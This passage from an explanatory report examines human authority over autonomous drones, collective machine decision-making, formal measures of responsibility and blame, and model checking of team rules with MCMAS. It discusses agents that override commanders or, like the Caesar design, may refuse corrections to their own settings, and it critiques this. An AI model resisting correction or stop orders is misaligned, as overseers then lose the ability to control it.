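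An absolute duty to stop can be dangerous when the machine is in the air. Cutting the motors over a crowd would stop the drone but could kill someone. Even hovering on standby would be dangerous if an aircraft were approaching. The phrase "safe state" in Article 14 allows the drone to land under control or finish avoiding a collision first. A workable rule would require the drone to start its safest available landing or hover immediately after a stop order, or within five seconds if it is avoiding a collision. The time limit prevents the exception from becoming a general power to refuse stop orders.

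A rule about stopping cannot help a falling drone, which has no safe state to reach. Microsoft's instruction to fail the task doesn't help either, because the drone will hit something whether or not it abandons its mission. A drone out of radio contact cannot receive a stop order, so it needs its own rule for when to land.

### Meaningful human control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offers a different test of whether people are in charge. The paper addresses a debate about autonomous weapons in which many participants demanded "meaningful human control" without defining it. A person who presses a button on a computer's advice may control very little, and a system may be under control even if nobody is operating it. The test has two conditions.

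The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The second, tracing, requires that its actions can be traced to at least one person in the chain of design and use. That person must be able to understand what the system can do and recognise that others may legitimately hold them to account for it. Both conditions adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza.

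The conditions are too abstract to check directly, but an engineer could derive requirements like these for the drone team.

| Condition | Candidate requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | If the camera or a commander reports people at the chosen crash site, the drone compares the sites again | Add people to one site in a simulation; the drone must switch if a clear site is in reach |
| Tracking | The choice of site does not depend on who owns the property | Swap the owners in the model; the choice must stay the same |
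| Tracing | No drone launches without a named commander who knows when it will refuse manual control | Ask the commander to predict its response in several situations |
| Tracing | A named person who understands each default approves it and accepts responsibility for that decision | Inspect the record and question the person |

The hangar rule fails the second requirement because the drone asks permission only for the team's own building. The rule on manual control does better because a commander presumably wants to avoid a collision. A drone that keeps control while it dodges an aircraft is therefore responding to the commander's reasons, even though it refuses the commander's request.

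That argument can go too far, because an engineer could defend almost any disobedience by claiming that the machine understood what the commander really wanted. The account also gives no procedure for when the designer, the commander and the public have different reasons. Tracking is therefore useful alongside a stop order but a poor substitute for one. Tracing has a similar weakness, because a team can name someone who understands the system but has no practical power to change it. Who deserves blame after a crash is a separate question.

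### Deciding as a group

Instead of giving one member authority, a team could decide together. Frasheri, Struhar and colleagues (2022), in *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making*, propose an approach called Caesar, after the senators who jointly killed Julius Caesar. Each agent passes a request from a person or another agent through three checks. For a nurse robot that receives a request to increase a patient's dose, they work as follows:

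1. The robot compares the request with its built-in ethical rules. It refuses a dose outside the permitted limits.
2. It checks its safety, security and privacy settings, including whether the sender has clearance to change a dose.
3. It estimates how far to trust the sender, based on rank and past behaviour.

The robot then weighs the results. It may accept a breach of its settings in an emergency, for example by letting a nurse perform a doctor's procedure when the patient would otherwise die. If it rejects a request and can adjust its own autonomy, it may promote itself from subordinate to peer and try to resolve the problem. If its autonomy is fixed, it may have to halt until a supervisor arrives, which would not help in an emergency such as a drone falling.

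The power to change role also creates a control problem. People cannot alter a Caesar agent's settings directly, because the agent first checks each change against its ethical rules and may refuse it. If those rules contain a mistake, the agent could reject the correction. Designers who use this approach should therefore keep the stop order outside the three checks.

Caesar also has no method for combining conflicting ethical views. Frasheri and colleagues describe a care home that runs short of medicine, where staff and robots must decide who gets it. If they fail to agree, none of the patients get medicine, which is worse than almost any allocation.

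False information is another weak point. Frasheri and colleagues simulated five cars at a junction whose traffic light turned green for emergency vehicles, with 800 runs for each scenario. A car that falsely claimed priority arrived sooner on average and delayed all the others, including a real priority vehicle. The simulated cars did not calculate trust, so the experiment shows how much a false claim can delay other cars but not whether Caesar would prevent this. Trust based on past behaviour may work in a care home, where the same staff and robots meet daily. It would be less useful after a disaster, when strangers form teams that soon disband.

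Voting is the other main approach. The survey *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2018) describes a proposal by Greene and colleagues in which some agents judge the options by duties and others by consequences or virtues. The group then combines their rankings, considering only feasible actions. The survey also describes a system by Noothigattu and colleagues that learns a model of each voter from answers to dilemmas about self-driving cars, then merges the models into one that decides new cases. The system is fast enough for an emergency because people have already voted. But what people say they prefer may differ from what they do, and in related research many wanted other people's cars, but not their own, to sacrifice passengers to save more pedestrians.

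Majority voting can also fail to produce a winner. Suppose three members of the drone team rank three landing sites:

| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bronze commander | Road | Pasture | Warehouse |
| Silver commander | Pasture | Warehouse | Road |
| Planning agent | Warehouse | Road | Pasture |

The road beats the pasture, the pasture beats the warehouse, and the warehouse beats the road, each by two votes to one, so no option wins overall. The team needs a tie-break rule, and whoever writes it decides the outcome. How to distribute the votes is just as contentious. If every commander, drone and planning agent in the two teams had one vote, people and machines would have five each. Several drones running the same software might also make the same mistake, and their votes would be counted as if they were independent opinions.

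Ethical limits can prevent some bad results. The simplest limit removes forbidden options, such as any landing among people, before the vote. It fails when every option is forbidden, because the group then has nothing to vote on. Loreggia and colleagues, whose work Yu and colleagues also describe, instead measure the distance between an agent's preferences and a set of ethical priorities. If the two are close enough, the agent may follow its own preferences.

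An agent's ranking can be a small distance from the ethical ranking and still contain a serious fault. The six options for a drone that has lost communication form 15 pairs. Suppose the ethical ranking puts hitting people last and hitting something in the air second to last, and an agent's ranking reverses only those two. If distance is measured simply as the share of pairs ordered differently, it is 1/15, or about 0.07, so the agent would pass a limit of 0.1. But if those were the only two options left, it would choose to hit people. A strict ban on reversing certain pairs would be safer than a limit on the overall distance.

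A drone with four seconds left cannot consult anyone. Before the mission, the team can use these methods to choose the drone's defaults, and it also has time to consult people outside the team, such as those who use the car park.

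## Working out who is responsible

After a drone injures someone, people may ask whose job it was to prevent the accident, whose actions led to it, who deserves blame, who has to explain it and who has to pay. These are all questions about responsibility, but they can have different answers.

### Five questions about one crash

Suppose a search drone's battery fails in flight and the drone falls on a pedestrian. A technician was assigned to test the battery before launch. The test would have revealed the fault, but the technician skipped it and recorded it as done. The silver commander read the record and ordered the launch. A rescue charity owns the drone.

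| Kind of responsibility | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Duty beforehand | Whose job was it to prevent this? | The technician's, for the test; the commander's, for launching only drones with a complete record |
| Causal contribution | Whose conduct made a difference? | The technician's and the commander's |
| Blameworthiness | Who knew enough to act better? | The technician, since the commander had no reason to doubt the record |
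| Accountability | Who has to explain? | The technician for the missing test, the commander for the launch |
| Liability | Who has to pay or accept a penalty? | The charity, if the law makes operators compensate victims regardless of fault; perhaps also the technician |

Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues formally define similar categories in *Collective Responsibility in Multiagent Settings* (2021). They call a party accountable if it failed to complete an allocated task that it could have completed, and sanctionable if it is to blame for breaking a norm that carries a penalty.

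Both definitions are narrower than ordinary usage. The commander completed every allocated task, but an investigator would still want an explanation of the launch. Under strict liability, a party has to pay whether or not it was at fault, so the charity might owe compensation even if the technician had done the test properly.

### How close each party was to being decisive

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure causal contribution with a number from 0 to 1:

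degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on this party's action. If the outcome already depended on that action, k is 0 and the party's degree of responsibility is 1. A party that did not help cause the outcome has a degree of 0.

When a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single voter could have changed the result, so no voter counts as a cause under a but-for test. But if five voters had switched sides, the score would have been 6–5 and each remaining vote for the winner would have been decisive. So k is 5, and each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the election had ended 6–5, each of the six winning voters would have a degree of 1.

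The same calculation applies to people who fail to stop something. Suppose a drone is heading for a building while two bronze commanders watch, and it will turn back only if both press a veto button. Neither does, and the drone crashes. The calculation gives a different result if either veto alone would have been enough.

| Rule | Facts to change before one commander is decisive | Degree for each |
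|---|---|---|
| Both vetoes needed | One: the other commander presses the button | 1/2 |
| Either veto enough | None | 1 |

These degrees add up to 2 under the second rule, so they are not shares of a fixed total. They also don't determine how to divide the damages. Chockler and Halpern note that in American law, a victim can sometimes recover the full amount from one wrongdoer when the other has no money.

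Engineers can also use the degree of responsibility to measure redundancy. If any one of three sensors can make a drone dodge an intruder and all three respond, each has a degree of 1/3 for the escape, and the drone could lose two of them and still dodge. A low degree is desirable for a sensor but may be a concern for a commander, because an organisation could reduce everyone's degree by requiring more signatures. For example, if ten people all had to press a button and nobody did, each would have a degree of 1/10.

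Unlike the but-for test, the definition can also connect the crew of the sinking boat to the death of the person they threw overboard, because it lets an analyst hold other facts fixed. If the analyst holds fixed that the boat stayed afloat, the death depends on the throw and the crew's degree of responsibility is 1. But this compares the throw with a situation in which an overloaded boat floats with everyone aboard. Chockler and Halpern offer an optional restriction to reasonable comparisons, and if it excludes this one, the degree is 0. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a refinement based on how normal each situation is.

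The basic formula does not account for the size of a contribution. Chockler and Halpern imagine a porch that can bear 999 pounds and collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on it and another dumps 100. They give each person a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and propose weights to reflect the difference. But the porch would have stood if either load had been missing, so by their own definition each degree is 1, with or without weights. Their proposal does work if either load alone would have broken the porch, because each degree is then 1/2 without weights, and the weights change the degrees to 0.9 for the heavier load and 0.1 for the lighter.

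*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) attributes responsibility when outcomes depend on chance. In its example, two self-driving vehicles crash at a snowy junction because neither brakes. If they had braked, the first would still have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6.

| Vehicles that do not brake | Probability of a crash |
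|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| Only the first | 0.6 |
| Only the second | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 |

They divide responsibility using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages how much each party adds over every order in which the parties could join in:

- first vehicle: ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64
- second vehicle: ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The first vehicle has the larger share because its brakes were more likely to work. The shares add up to 0.88 because a 0.12 chance of a crash would have remained even if both had braked.

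### What each party believed

Chockler and Halpern define a party's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility it should have expected to bear for its action, given its beliefs beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle holds a live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks every rifle is equally likely to hold the live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

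This measure can reverse the earlier result for the two commanders. Suppose the first commander did nothing because the second seemed 80 per cent likely to press the button.

| Rule | Degree if the second presses | Degree if the second does not | First commander's blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both vetoes needed | 1 | 1/2 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.9 |
| Either veto enough | 0, because there is no crash | 1 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 |

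When both vetoes are needed, a commander who expects a colleague to veto has good reason to do the same. But when one veto is enough, that expectation becomes an excuse for not vetoing, and commanders could reduce their blame by trusting colleagues too readily.

The remedy is to judge blame by the beliefs that a party ought to have had. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame for the patient's death is 0 under the doctor's actual beliefs, but a lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known. For a drone team, a sensible standard is that commanders should have known what their own screens showed. If the first commander's screen showed that the second commander's link was down, the first commander's blame is 1/2 under the first rule and 1 under the second.

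### Who could have prevented the outcome

Another approach starts from what each party was able to do. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt stated, and then criticised, the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Computer scientists often interpret "could have done otherwise" as having had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever anyone else did.

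Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, add that to be blameworthy, the party must have known which strategy would work. In their example, a self-driving truck with failed brakes approaches a junction. Whether a car driver should speed up or slow down to avoid it depends on the truck's speed, which she cannot judge. She makes the wrong choice and they collide. She is not to blame, because she could have prevented the crash but didn't know how. A self-driving car that received the truck's exact speed by radio and made the same choice would be to blame.

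Formally, a party is to blame for an outcome if the outcome happened and the party had an action that would have prevented it in every situation the party could not tell apart from the real one.

Naumov and Tao apply this definition to groups by pooling what the members know. Suppose a drone knows that its battery will last one more minute, and a commander knows which nearby field is empty. If neither shares this and the drone hits a house, the pair is to blame because their combined knowledge was enough to prevent the crash. Blaming the pair is a fair criticism of how the team communicates, but it would be unfair to blame either member on that basis alone.

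Under this definition, any group that contains a blameworthy group is also blameworthy, even if the only added member is the team's cook. *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) also bases responsibility on strategies and knowledge. In the 2021 paper, Yazdanpanah and colleagues exclude the cook by considering only the smallest groups that could have prevented the outcome. They suggest dividing a group's responsibility among its members with the Shapley value or a similar method.

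The approaches can disagree about the two commanders.

| Rule | Degree for each | Could one commander have prevented the crash? | Smallest group that could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both vetoes needed | 1/2 | No | The two together |
| Either veto enough | 1 | Yes | Each commander alone |

Under the first rule, the commanders are responsible as a pair but not individually. That seems too lenient if both saw the danger and did nothing. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) describes another standard, best-effort responsibility, that fits this case better. Three people vote in secret and unanimously decide to kill a cat. None of them could have saved it alone, but each is responsible for not casting the vote most likely to save it. Similarly, each commander is responsible for not pressing the veto button, which could only have helped.

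### When people decide in turn

In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) say there is a responsibility gap when no individual could have prevented a harmful outcome, and diffusion when several individuals could have, which lets each blame the others. In the commanders' case, there is a gap if both must veto an action to stop it, and diffusion if either veto is enough.

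Having people decide in turn sometimes helps, because those who decide later know what the others did. In one example, a dance team must send a man and a woman in matching colours to a ceremony, but Ann, Bob and Charles all choose different colours. If they choose at the same time, none of them could have guaranteed a match. If Ann chooses first, both men could have matched her. If she chooses last, only she is responsible, because she could have matched either man.

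Taking turns does not settle who is responsible when a prisoner on death row is denied clemency. In many American states, a prisoner escapes execution only if a board and the governor both support clemency. If the board refuses first, the governor can do nothing, and the board could not have guaranteed the governor's support. If the prisoner is executed and turns out to be innocent, neither the board nor the governor is individually responsible.

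Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, address such cases by asking who is responsible for nobody being responsible. If both vetoes are needed and the first commander presses the button, the second alone decides whether the drone crashes. By not pressing it, the first commander leaves nobody individually responsible and so has second-order responsibility. Jiang and Naumov prove that if n agents each act once, in turn, someone is always responsible at some level up to n. This avoids a circle of blame but can seem arbitrary, because if neither commander would ever have pressed the button, only the one whose turn came first is responsible.

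A team may also have to answer for the harm of doing nothing. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) discusses the rule for launching American nuclear missiles, under which the President gives the order and two officers must then turn their keys together. All three are responsible for a launch, because any of them could have stopped it, but nobody is responsible for a failure to launch, because none of them alone could have guaranteed a launch.

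They prove that when everyone is fully informed, a yes-or-no decision leaves no responsibility gap for either answer only if, however events unfold, some agent can at some point guarantee either answer. For example, a dean who can decide a question alone but passes it to a committee remains responsible for whatever the committee decides.

This result matters for a drone team because both flying and staying on the ground can do harm. If the team always wants an individual to be responsible for the decision, one person must at some point be able to settle whether the drone flies. A commander who has that power and delegates the decision to the planning agent remains responsible, like the dean. The theorem does not cover decisions with three or more options, such as flying, waiting and cancelling.

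Mohsen and Naumov turn responsibility into a design requirement. A decision process has k-oversight if, whenever a harmful outcome occurs, at least k agents could each have prevented it. For example, suppose someone must decide whether to launch a drone with a weak battery. If it is launched, someone must then decide whether to land it at once, which is still safe, or let it continue and crash. The process has 1-oversight if one commander makes both decisions, and 2-oversight if the silver commander makes the first and a bronze commander makes the second.

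Their algorithm works backwards from the harmful outcomes and in effect counts the separate wrong choices needed to reach one. This gives the highest possible k, and they prove that k agents are enough to achieve it. The algorithm is fast if the team can list every state, but it assumes that designers can assign any branching point to any agent. Engineers therefore need to take care with branching points that depend on something no agent controls, such as a gust of wind. The definition also leaves out what the agents know and whether any of them is human.

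Jiang and Naumov treat having several responsible agents as a fault, but k-oversight requires it. Both positions are reasonable, because a crash is less likely when more people can stop it, but each of them then has more colleagues to blame afterwards. A team can reduce the risk of a crash and still keep responsibility clear if it lets several people stop a flight and names one of them to explain what happened.

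### Whether a permitted choice excuses

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and alternative actions out of their measures. They point out that President Truman was clearly in part responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging his decision morally also requires considering what else he could have done.

In a dilemma, whether an agent could have prevented the harm depends on how the harm is described. When Naumov and Yew's agent kills Alice rather than Bob, it could have saved Alice but could not have saved both. Likewise, a drone that climbs away from the stadium and hits the aircraft could have avoided that collision but not all harm. Being able to avoid a particular harm is not enough for blame, because otherwise the drone would deserve blame whatever it did.

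One possible test is to blame an agent only if some permitted action would have avoided the harm it caused. This works when only one action is permitted, but fails when two permitted actions are tied. Each would have avoided the harm done by the other, so the agent again deserves blame whichever it chooses.

A better test compares the harm the agent should have expected from its choice with the smallest expected harm among its options. In the earlier stadium example, if the collision has a 0.3 chance of bringing down the aircraft, climbing has an expected harm of 7.4 and crashing into the crowd has an expected harm of 10. Crashing into the crowd therefore has an avoidable excess of 2.6, and climbing has none. If the options tie, neither has any excess.

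Mu and Najib make a similar subtraction with probabilities. If a vehicle takes a turn that is certain to make it late when the other turn had a 0.2 chance of doing so, its responsibility for being late is at most 0.8. This approach suits a consequentialist better than someone who thinks diverting danger onto the aircraft's passengers is wrong in itself.

A permitted choice can clear an agent of blame for making it, but only if the principle and utilities behind the permission are sound. If engineers gave their own hangar too high a utility, they are to blame for the result, even if the drone followed its rules perfectly. The injured people are still owed an explanation and probably compensation.

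Lawyers distinguish a justification, which shows that an action was right, from an excuse, which concedes that it was wrong but denies or reduces the blame. A commander who chose the worse site with four seconds to think has an excuse. The sacrifice needed to prevent a harm can also matter, and *The Limits of Morality in Strategic Games* (2019) uses it to define the degree of blameworthiness. A commander who could have saved a pedestrian by wrecking an empty drone has a much weaker excuse than one who would have had to abandon a trapped family.

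### Who created the dilemma

Even if an agent makes the best choice in a dilemma, it or someone else may have caused the dilemma. Suppose the drone's designer set a small battery reserve, and the silver commander approved a route over the stadium when there was a safe route over empty fields. A bronze commander then saw a low-battery warning and told the drone to continue, although it could still have landed in a field.

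| Party | Could it have prevented all harm? | Did it know how? | Did it remove the last harmless option? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Yes, with a larger reserve | Only if tests had shown the problem | No |
| Silver commander | Yes, with the other route | No, the battery looked healthy | No |
| Bronze commander | Yes, by landing the drone | Yes | Yes |
| Drone over the stadium | No | No | No |

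The last column uses another standard that Mohsen and Naumov describe, under which an agent is responsible for "seeing to" harm if its action removes the last chance of a harmless outcome. This standard identifies who turned a risky flight into a dilemma. But when agents act in turn, at most one can meet it, so those who were careless earlier are not held responsible.

Asking what each party could have prevented and should have known gives a fairer result. The bronze commander is clearly to blame. The designer is also to blame if nobody tested the reserve, because people should not benefit from ignorance they could easily have corrected. The silver commander may also be at fault, since avoiding a full stadium is sensible even when the battery looks healthy.

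### Machines that nobody can predict

The responsibility gaps described so far result from how a group makes decisions, but the term also refers to gaps that arise with machines that cannot be moral agents. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody can fully predict or control a machine that learns during use, so it is unfair to hold its manufacturer or operator responsible for everything it does.

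Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). If such a weapon commits a war crime, its programmers may not have been able to foresee it, the commanding officer did not choose the target, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using these weapons in war would be unethical.

Daniel Tigard argued in *There is no techno-responsibility gap* (2021) that people have several ways of holding someone responsible and can adapt them to new technology. Peter Königs (2022) doubted that a responsibility gap would be as serious a problem as many writers assume.

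For the drones described here, the responsibility gap seems small, because engineers wrote the drones' rules and commanders decide whether to launch. A team that flies an unpredictable drone over people also knows it is unpredictable, so being unable to foresee a particular crash does not excuse ignoring the risk. A gap is more plausible when a drone has learned its behaviour from data and everyone involved took reasonable care.

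### Blaming a team of people and machines

Another possible answer is to hold the whole team responsible. The philosopher Stephanie Collins has argued that organisations can be wrongdoers in their own right and can be aware of their wrongdoing through their members. Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, asks what happens when some of the members are machines. His argument has four steps:

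1. An agent can be culpable only if it has some grasp of moral matters, which is why people do not hold a dog morally guilty for dirtying a carpet.
2. An organisation has this grasp through its human members, and current AI systems probably lack it.
3. An agent is culpable for a particular action only if it could bring its moral grasp to bear on that action.
4. A mixed group is therefore culpable for an action only if people play an appropriate role in bringing it about.

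Storrs-Fox argues that the human members may not form a group capable of acting, which is a problem for the seemingly simpler option of blaming them as a group. For example, a company's left-handed employees have no goals or actions of their own as a group, and replacing all their right-handed colleagues with machines would not change that. He also thinks blaming only individuals can leave out part of the wrong. In the British scandal over infected blood products, for instance, each person's share of the blame might be very small compared with the harm.

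Storrs-Fox argues persuasively about where people need to be in an organisation, but leaves open which roles are appropriate. For a drone that has lost contact, much depends on whether choosing its fallback in advance counts as an appropriate role. It probably should, if the person who chose the fallback understood the situations in which the drone would use it.

Unlike a large company, a disaster-response team may disband within days, leaving no group to apologise or pay. The organisations that supply the people and drones last longer, so they should agree before the mission which of them will answer for the team.

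In *Group agency and artificial intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List tentatively defends the view that AI systems, like corporations, might qualify as responsible agents under certain conditions. Even if he is right, holding a drone responsible would not meet an injured pedestrian's needs if the drone could not explain its actions or pay compensation.

### Requirements a team can check

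A team can turn much of this into requirements, starting with "for every serious harm, some informed human could have prevented it". To make that precise, the engineer can require that every run of the model that ends in serious harm contains an earlier moment at which some person

- had a plan that would have prevented the harm whatever anyone else did,
- could tell from the available information that the plan would work, and
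- had enough time to carry it out, for example 30 seconds.

The time limit excludes cases like the hangar authorisation, where the commander may have only seconds to answer.

This requirement is too easy to meet if "serious harm" covers only crashes, because any commander knows that keeping the drones on the ground prevents every crash. Mohsen and Naumov avoid a similar problem in an example about three factories that could poison the fish in three lakes. They count the death of the fish in any lake as harm, so a factory cannot escape responsibility by moving its waste from one lake to another. For a drone team, serious harm should likewise include leaving a casualty undiscovered when a flight could have found them. Grounding the drones would then not always avoid serious harm, and a run in which nobody could have avoided both harms is a dilemma that the team should have on its list.

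The requirement can also be too strict, because no plan can guarantee that a well-maintained battery will not fail. The team can instead require that some informed person could have kept the probability of serious harm below a stated limit. *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) provides a logic for such statements, which combines probability, time, knowledge and the abilities of groups, and an efficient procedure for checking the statements against a model.

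Other requirements cover what the main one leaves out.

| Requirement | What to check |
|---|---|
| One person can stop a flight without anyone else's agreement | The rules that divide authority |
| The drone warns a commander before its last harmless option disappears | Simulated flights with failing batteries and lost contact |
| The log records what each commander's screen showed, and when | A replay of a sample flight |
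| A named person must explain each serious harm, and a named organisation must compensate the victims | The agreement signed before the mission |

The person who has to explain a harm is not necessarily the one who deserves blame for it. If the team blames whoever has to explain the harm, that person has a reason to hide mistakes, and the others have little reason to report their own.

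## Checking a design with a model checker

A team can use model checking to test its requirements for ethical choice and authority before any drone flies. *Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* uses MCMAS, an open-source model checker for systems with several agents. The results are exact, but some of the formulas require less than the rules they represent.

### People and drones in the same format

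MCMAS describes every person and every machine by the same four parts.

| Part | Contents | Drone | Bronze commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local states | The situations the agent can be in, which other agents cannot see | On the ground; moving towards its task; above the safe altitude | Monitoring the video feed; requesting manual control; in manual control |
| Actions | What the agent can do, which all other agents can see | Launch; move to the target; warn about altitude | Analyse the video; request manual control |
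| Protocol | The actions available in each local state | On the ground: receive a launch command, or launch | While monitoring: analyse the video, or request control |
| Evolution function | The next local state | From moving towards its task to above the safe altitude, once it passes 500 feet | From requesting control to having it, unless the drone is handling an emergency or a low battery |

This format is called an interpreted system. Akintunde, Yazdanpanah and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Specification of Actual Trust in Multiagent Systems*, give the general definition. If agent i is in local state l, its next local state is

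l′ = tᵢ(l, a₁, …, aₙ, a_E)

where a₁ to aₙ are the actions that all n agents take in that step and a_E is the action of the environment agent. The evolution function tᵢ depends on what the other agents do but not on their local states. In the drone model, a bronze commander therefore cannot look up whether the drone is in an emergency. The commander's evolution function instead checks whether the drone is performing one of its emergency actions.

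A protocol can offer several actions in the same state, and the checker tries all of them. This is a sensible way to represent people, because the engineer doesn't have to predict whether a commander will request control. But the checker tries only the actions in the protocol, so it covers a commander who falls asleep or presses the wrong button only if the engineer adds that behaviour.

### Writing the requirements as formulas

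The formulas combine statements about the agents with a few operators.

| Operator | Plain reading |
|---|---|
| AG p | p is true in every state of every run |
| AX p | p is true in the next state, whatever the agents do |
| AF p | On every run, p is true sooner or later |
| K(i, p) | Agent i knows that p is true |

In the technical sense used here, an agent knows p if p is true in every reachable state of the whole system in which the agent's local state is the same as it is now.

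When one drone loses contact, the silver commander must stop the other drone in the team. The formulas below use plain-word labels, and → means "if the first is true, so is the second".

- AG(drone 1 has lost contact → AX(the silver commander orders drone 2 to stop))
- AG(the order to stop is given → AX(drone 2 is on standby and the silver commander requests a new plan))

Together, these put drone 2 on standby two steps after drone 1 loses contact. Two more formulas cover manual control:

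- AG(the bronze commander requests manual control → AX(manual control is allowed))
- AG(manual control is allowed → AX(the bronze commander has manual control))

The choice between the hangar and the car park takes four:

- AG(the drone considers the hangar → AX(it asks the silver commander))
- AG(it asks → AX(the commander authorises or refuses))
- AG(the commander authorises → AX(the drone hits the hangar))
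- AG(the commander refuses → AX(the drone hits the car park))

### The size of the search

The full model has 11 agents and 31 formulas. MCMAS found about 7 × 10³⁸ reachable states and finished in 9.5 seconds.

That is roughly the number of combinations of 129 yes-or-no facts. Models get this large because every new variable multiplies the number of possible states, a problem known as state explosion. Eleven agents with 20 local states each have 20¹¹, or about 2 × 10¹⁴, possible combinations. If the engineer also gives three drones an altitude between 1 and 1,000 feet, the total grows a billionfold.

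MCMAS stores sets of states as compact diagrams, because no computer could visit 7 × 10³⁸ states one at a time. It can handle "every state in which drone 1 has a low battery" in one operation, without listing those states. The method works well when a model has a regular structure, but a small increase in the model's size can still exhaust the computer's memory.

Abeywickrama and Ramchurn take the number of states as evidence that their model scales. It shows that the tool can handle a team of this size, but one timing cannot show how the time grows as teams get larger. The number of states also doesn't measure how realistic the model is, since an engineer could double it by adding a light that is either on or off and affects nothing else.

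### A commander who refuses

One check failed, and MCMAS returned a run in which the drone asks to hit the hangar and the silver commander refuses. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn describe the failed formula as requiring the commander's authorisation before the drone may hit the hangar, and they use the run to explain to the engineer why that crash is not permitted.

A refusal cannot break a rule of that kind. If the commander refuses and the drone then hits the car park, all four of the formulas above are true. The second accepts either answer, the third applies only after an authorisation, and the fourth requires exactly this crash. The formula that failed must have been stronger, such as

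AG(the drone asks → AX(the commander authorises))

This formula requires consent, but the rule does not. The counterexample shows a person making a choice that the rule permits, so the formula is too strict, and the counterexample shows no fault in the drone. Engineers normally respond to a counterexample by changing the model until the check passes. The simplest change here would be to delete "refuse" from the commander's protocol, but that would remove the authority the rule is meant to protect.

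The run is still useful as an illustration. To confirm that the commander can refuse, an engineer could use the operator EF, which means "some run reaches a state where". The formula EF(the commander refuses) should pass, and the model checker can then show a run in which the commander refuses.

A real fault would be a drone that hit the hangar after a refusal, or without asking. The fourth formula catches the first case, but none of the four catches the second, because a drone that never enters the state of considering the hangar never has to ask. The missing requirement is

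AG((the commander is not authorising and the drone has not hit the hangar) → AX(the drone has not hit the hangar))

It needs the clause about not having already hit the hangar. Without that clause, it would fail one step after an authorised crash, when the drone is still in the wreckage but the commander is no longer authorising anything.

### Where the formulas and the rules differ

Several other formulas, as printed, do not match the rules that the text of the study gives for them.

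| Rule in the text | Formula as printed | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| The commander gets manual control only if the drone is not in an emergency or low on battery | Every request leads to permission at the next step | The formula passes if a drone hands over control while it is dodging an intruder |
| A drone must not enter a no-fly zone | If a drone enters one, the environment agent registers the entry at the next step | The formula passes if a drone flies through the zone every day and sets off the alert each time |
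| After a launch command, both drones launch at some point | Drone 1 launches at some point, and drone 2 is launching when the command is given | The formula fails if drone 2 launches one step later |
| In an emergency, the commander knows that manual control is unavailable | Whenever the commander requests control, the commander knows that it is allowed | The formula never mentions an emergency |

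Some of these may be printing errors. The label definitions could also supply part of what is missing, for example if "requests manual control" were defined to be true only when the drone is healthy. But then readers would have to look up the label to understand the formula, and the formula would not cover the case that caused the dispute, a request during an emergency.

The formula about knowledge is the furthest from its rule. An agent can know only what is true, so the printed formula implies that manual control is allowed at the very moment of every request. A single request during an emergency would break it. A closer translation is

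AG(the drone is in an emergency → K(bronze commander, manual control is not allowed))

This version might well fail. If a commander monitoring the video has the same local state whether or not the drone has met an intruder, the commander cannot know about the emergency. To pass, the design would need an alert that changes the commander's state.

A companion formula requires the same fact to be common knowledge in the whole group, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses proved in the 1980s that agents cannot gain common knowledge by sending messages over a link that may lose them, so a real team linked by radio should not rely on this requirement.

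The formulas for the ethical dilemmas are the weakest. For each set of consequences that a principle allows, the engineer writes one state in which the drone evaluates those consequences and another that lists and explains the matching actions. The formula requires the first state to lead to the second:

AG(the drone evaluates consequence set 1 → AX(the drone explains action set 1))

Abeywickrama and Ramchurn note that these two states do not alter anyone's behaviour. The check can therefore catch a mismatched pair of lists, but it would pass even if the engineer had entered the utilities the wrong way round, or if the drone explained that it should use the field and then flew into the crowd. A formula about the drone's conduct would be more valuable, for instance

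AG((contact has been lost too long and an empty field is in reach) → AX(the drone does not hit people))

Even a well-written formula can pass for the wrong reason. "If p, then q at the next step" is true when p never happens. If a typing error prevents bad weather from ever occurring in the model, the rule that keeps drones on the ground in a storm passes at once. Checking EF p, which is true only if p can occur, alongside every such formula catches this problem.

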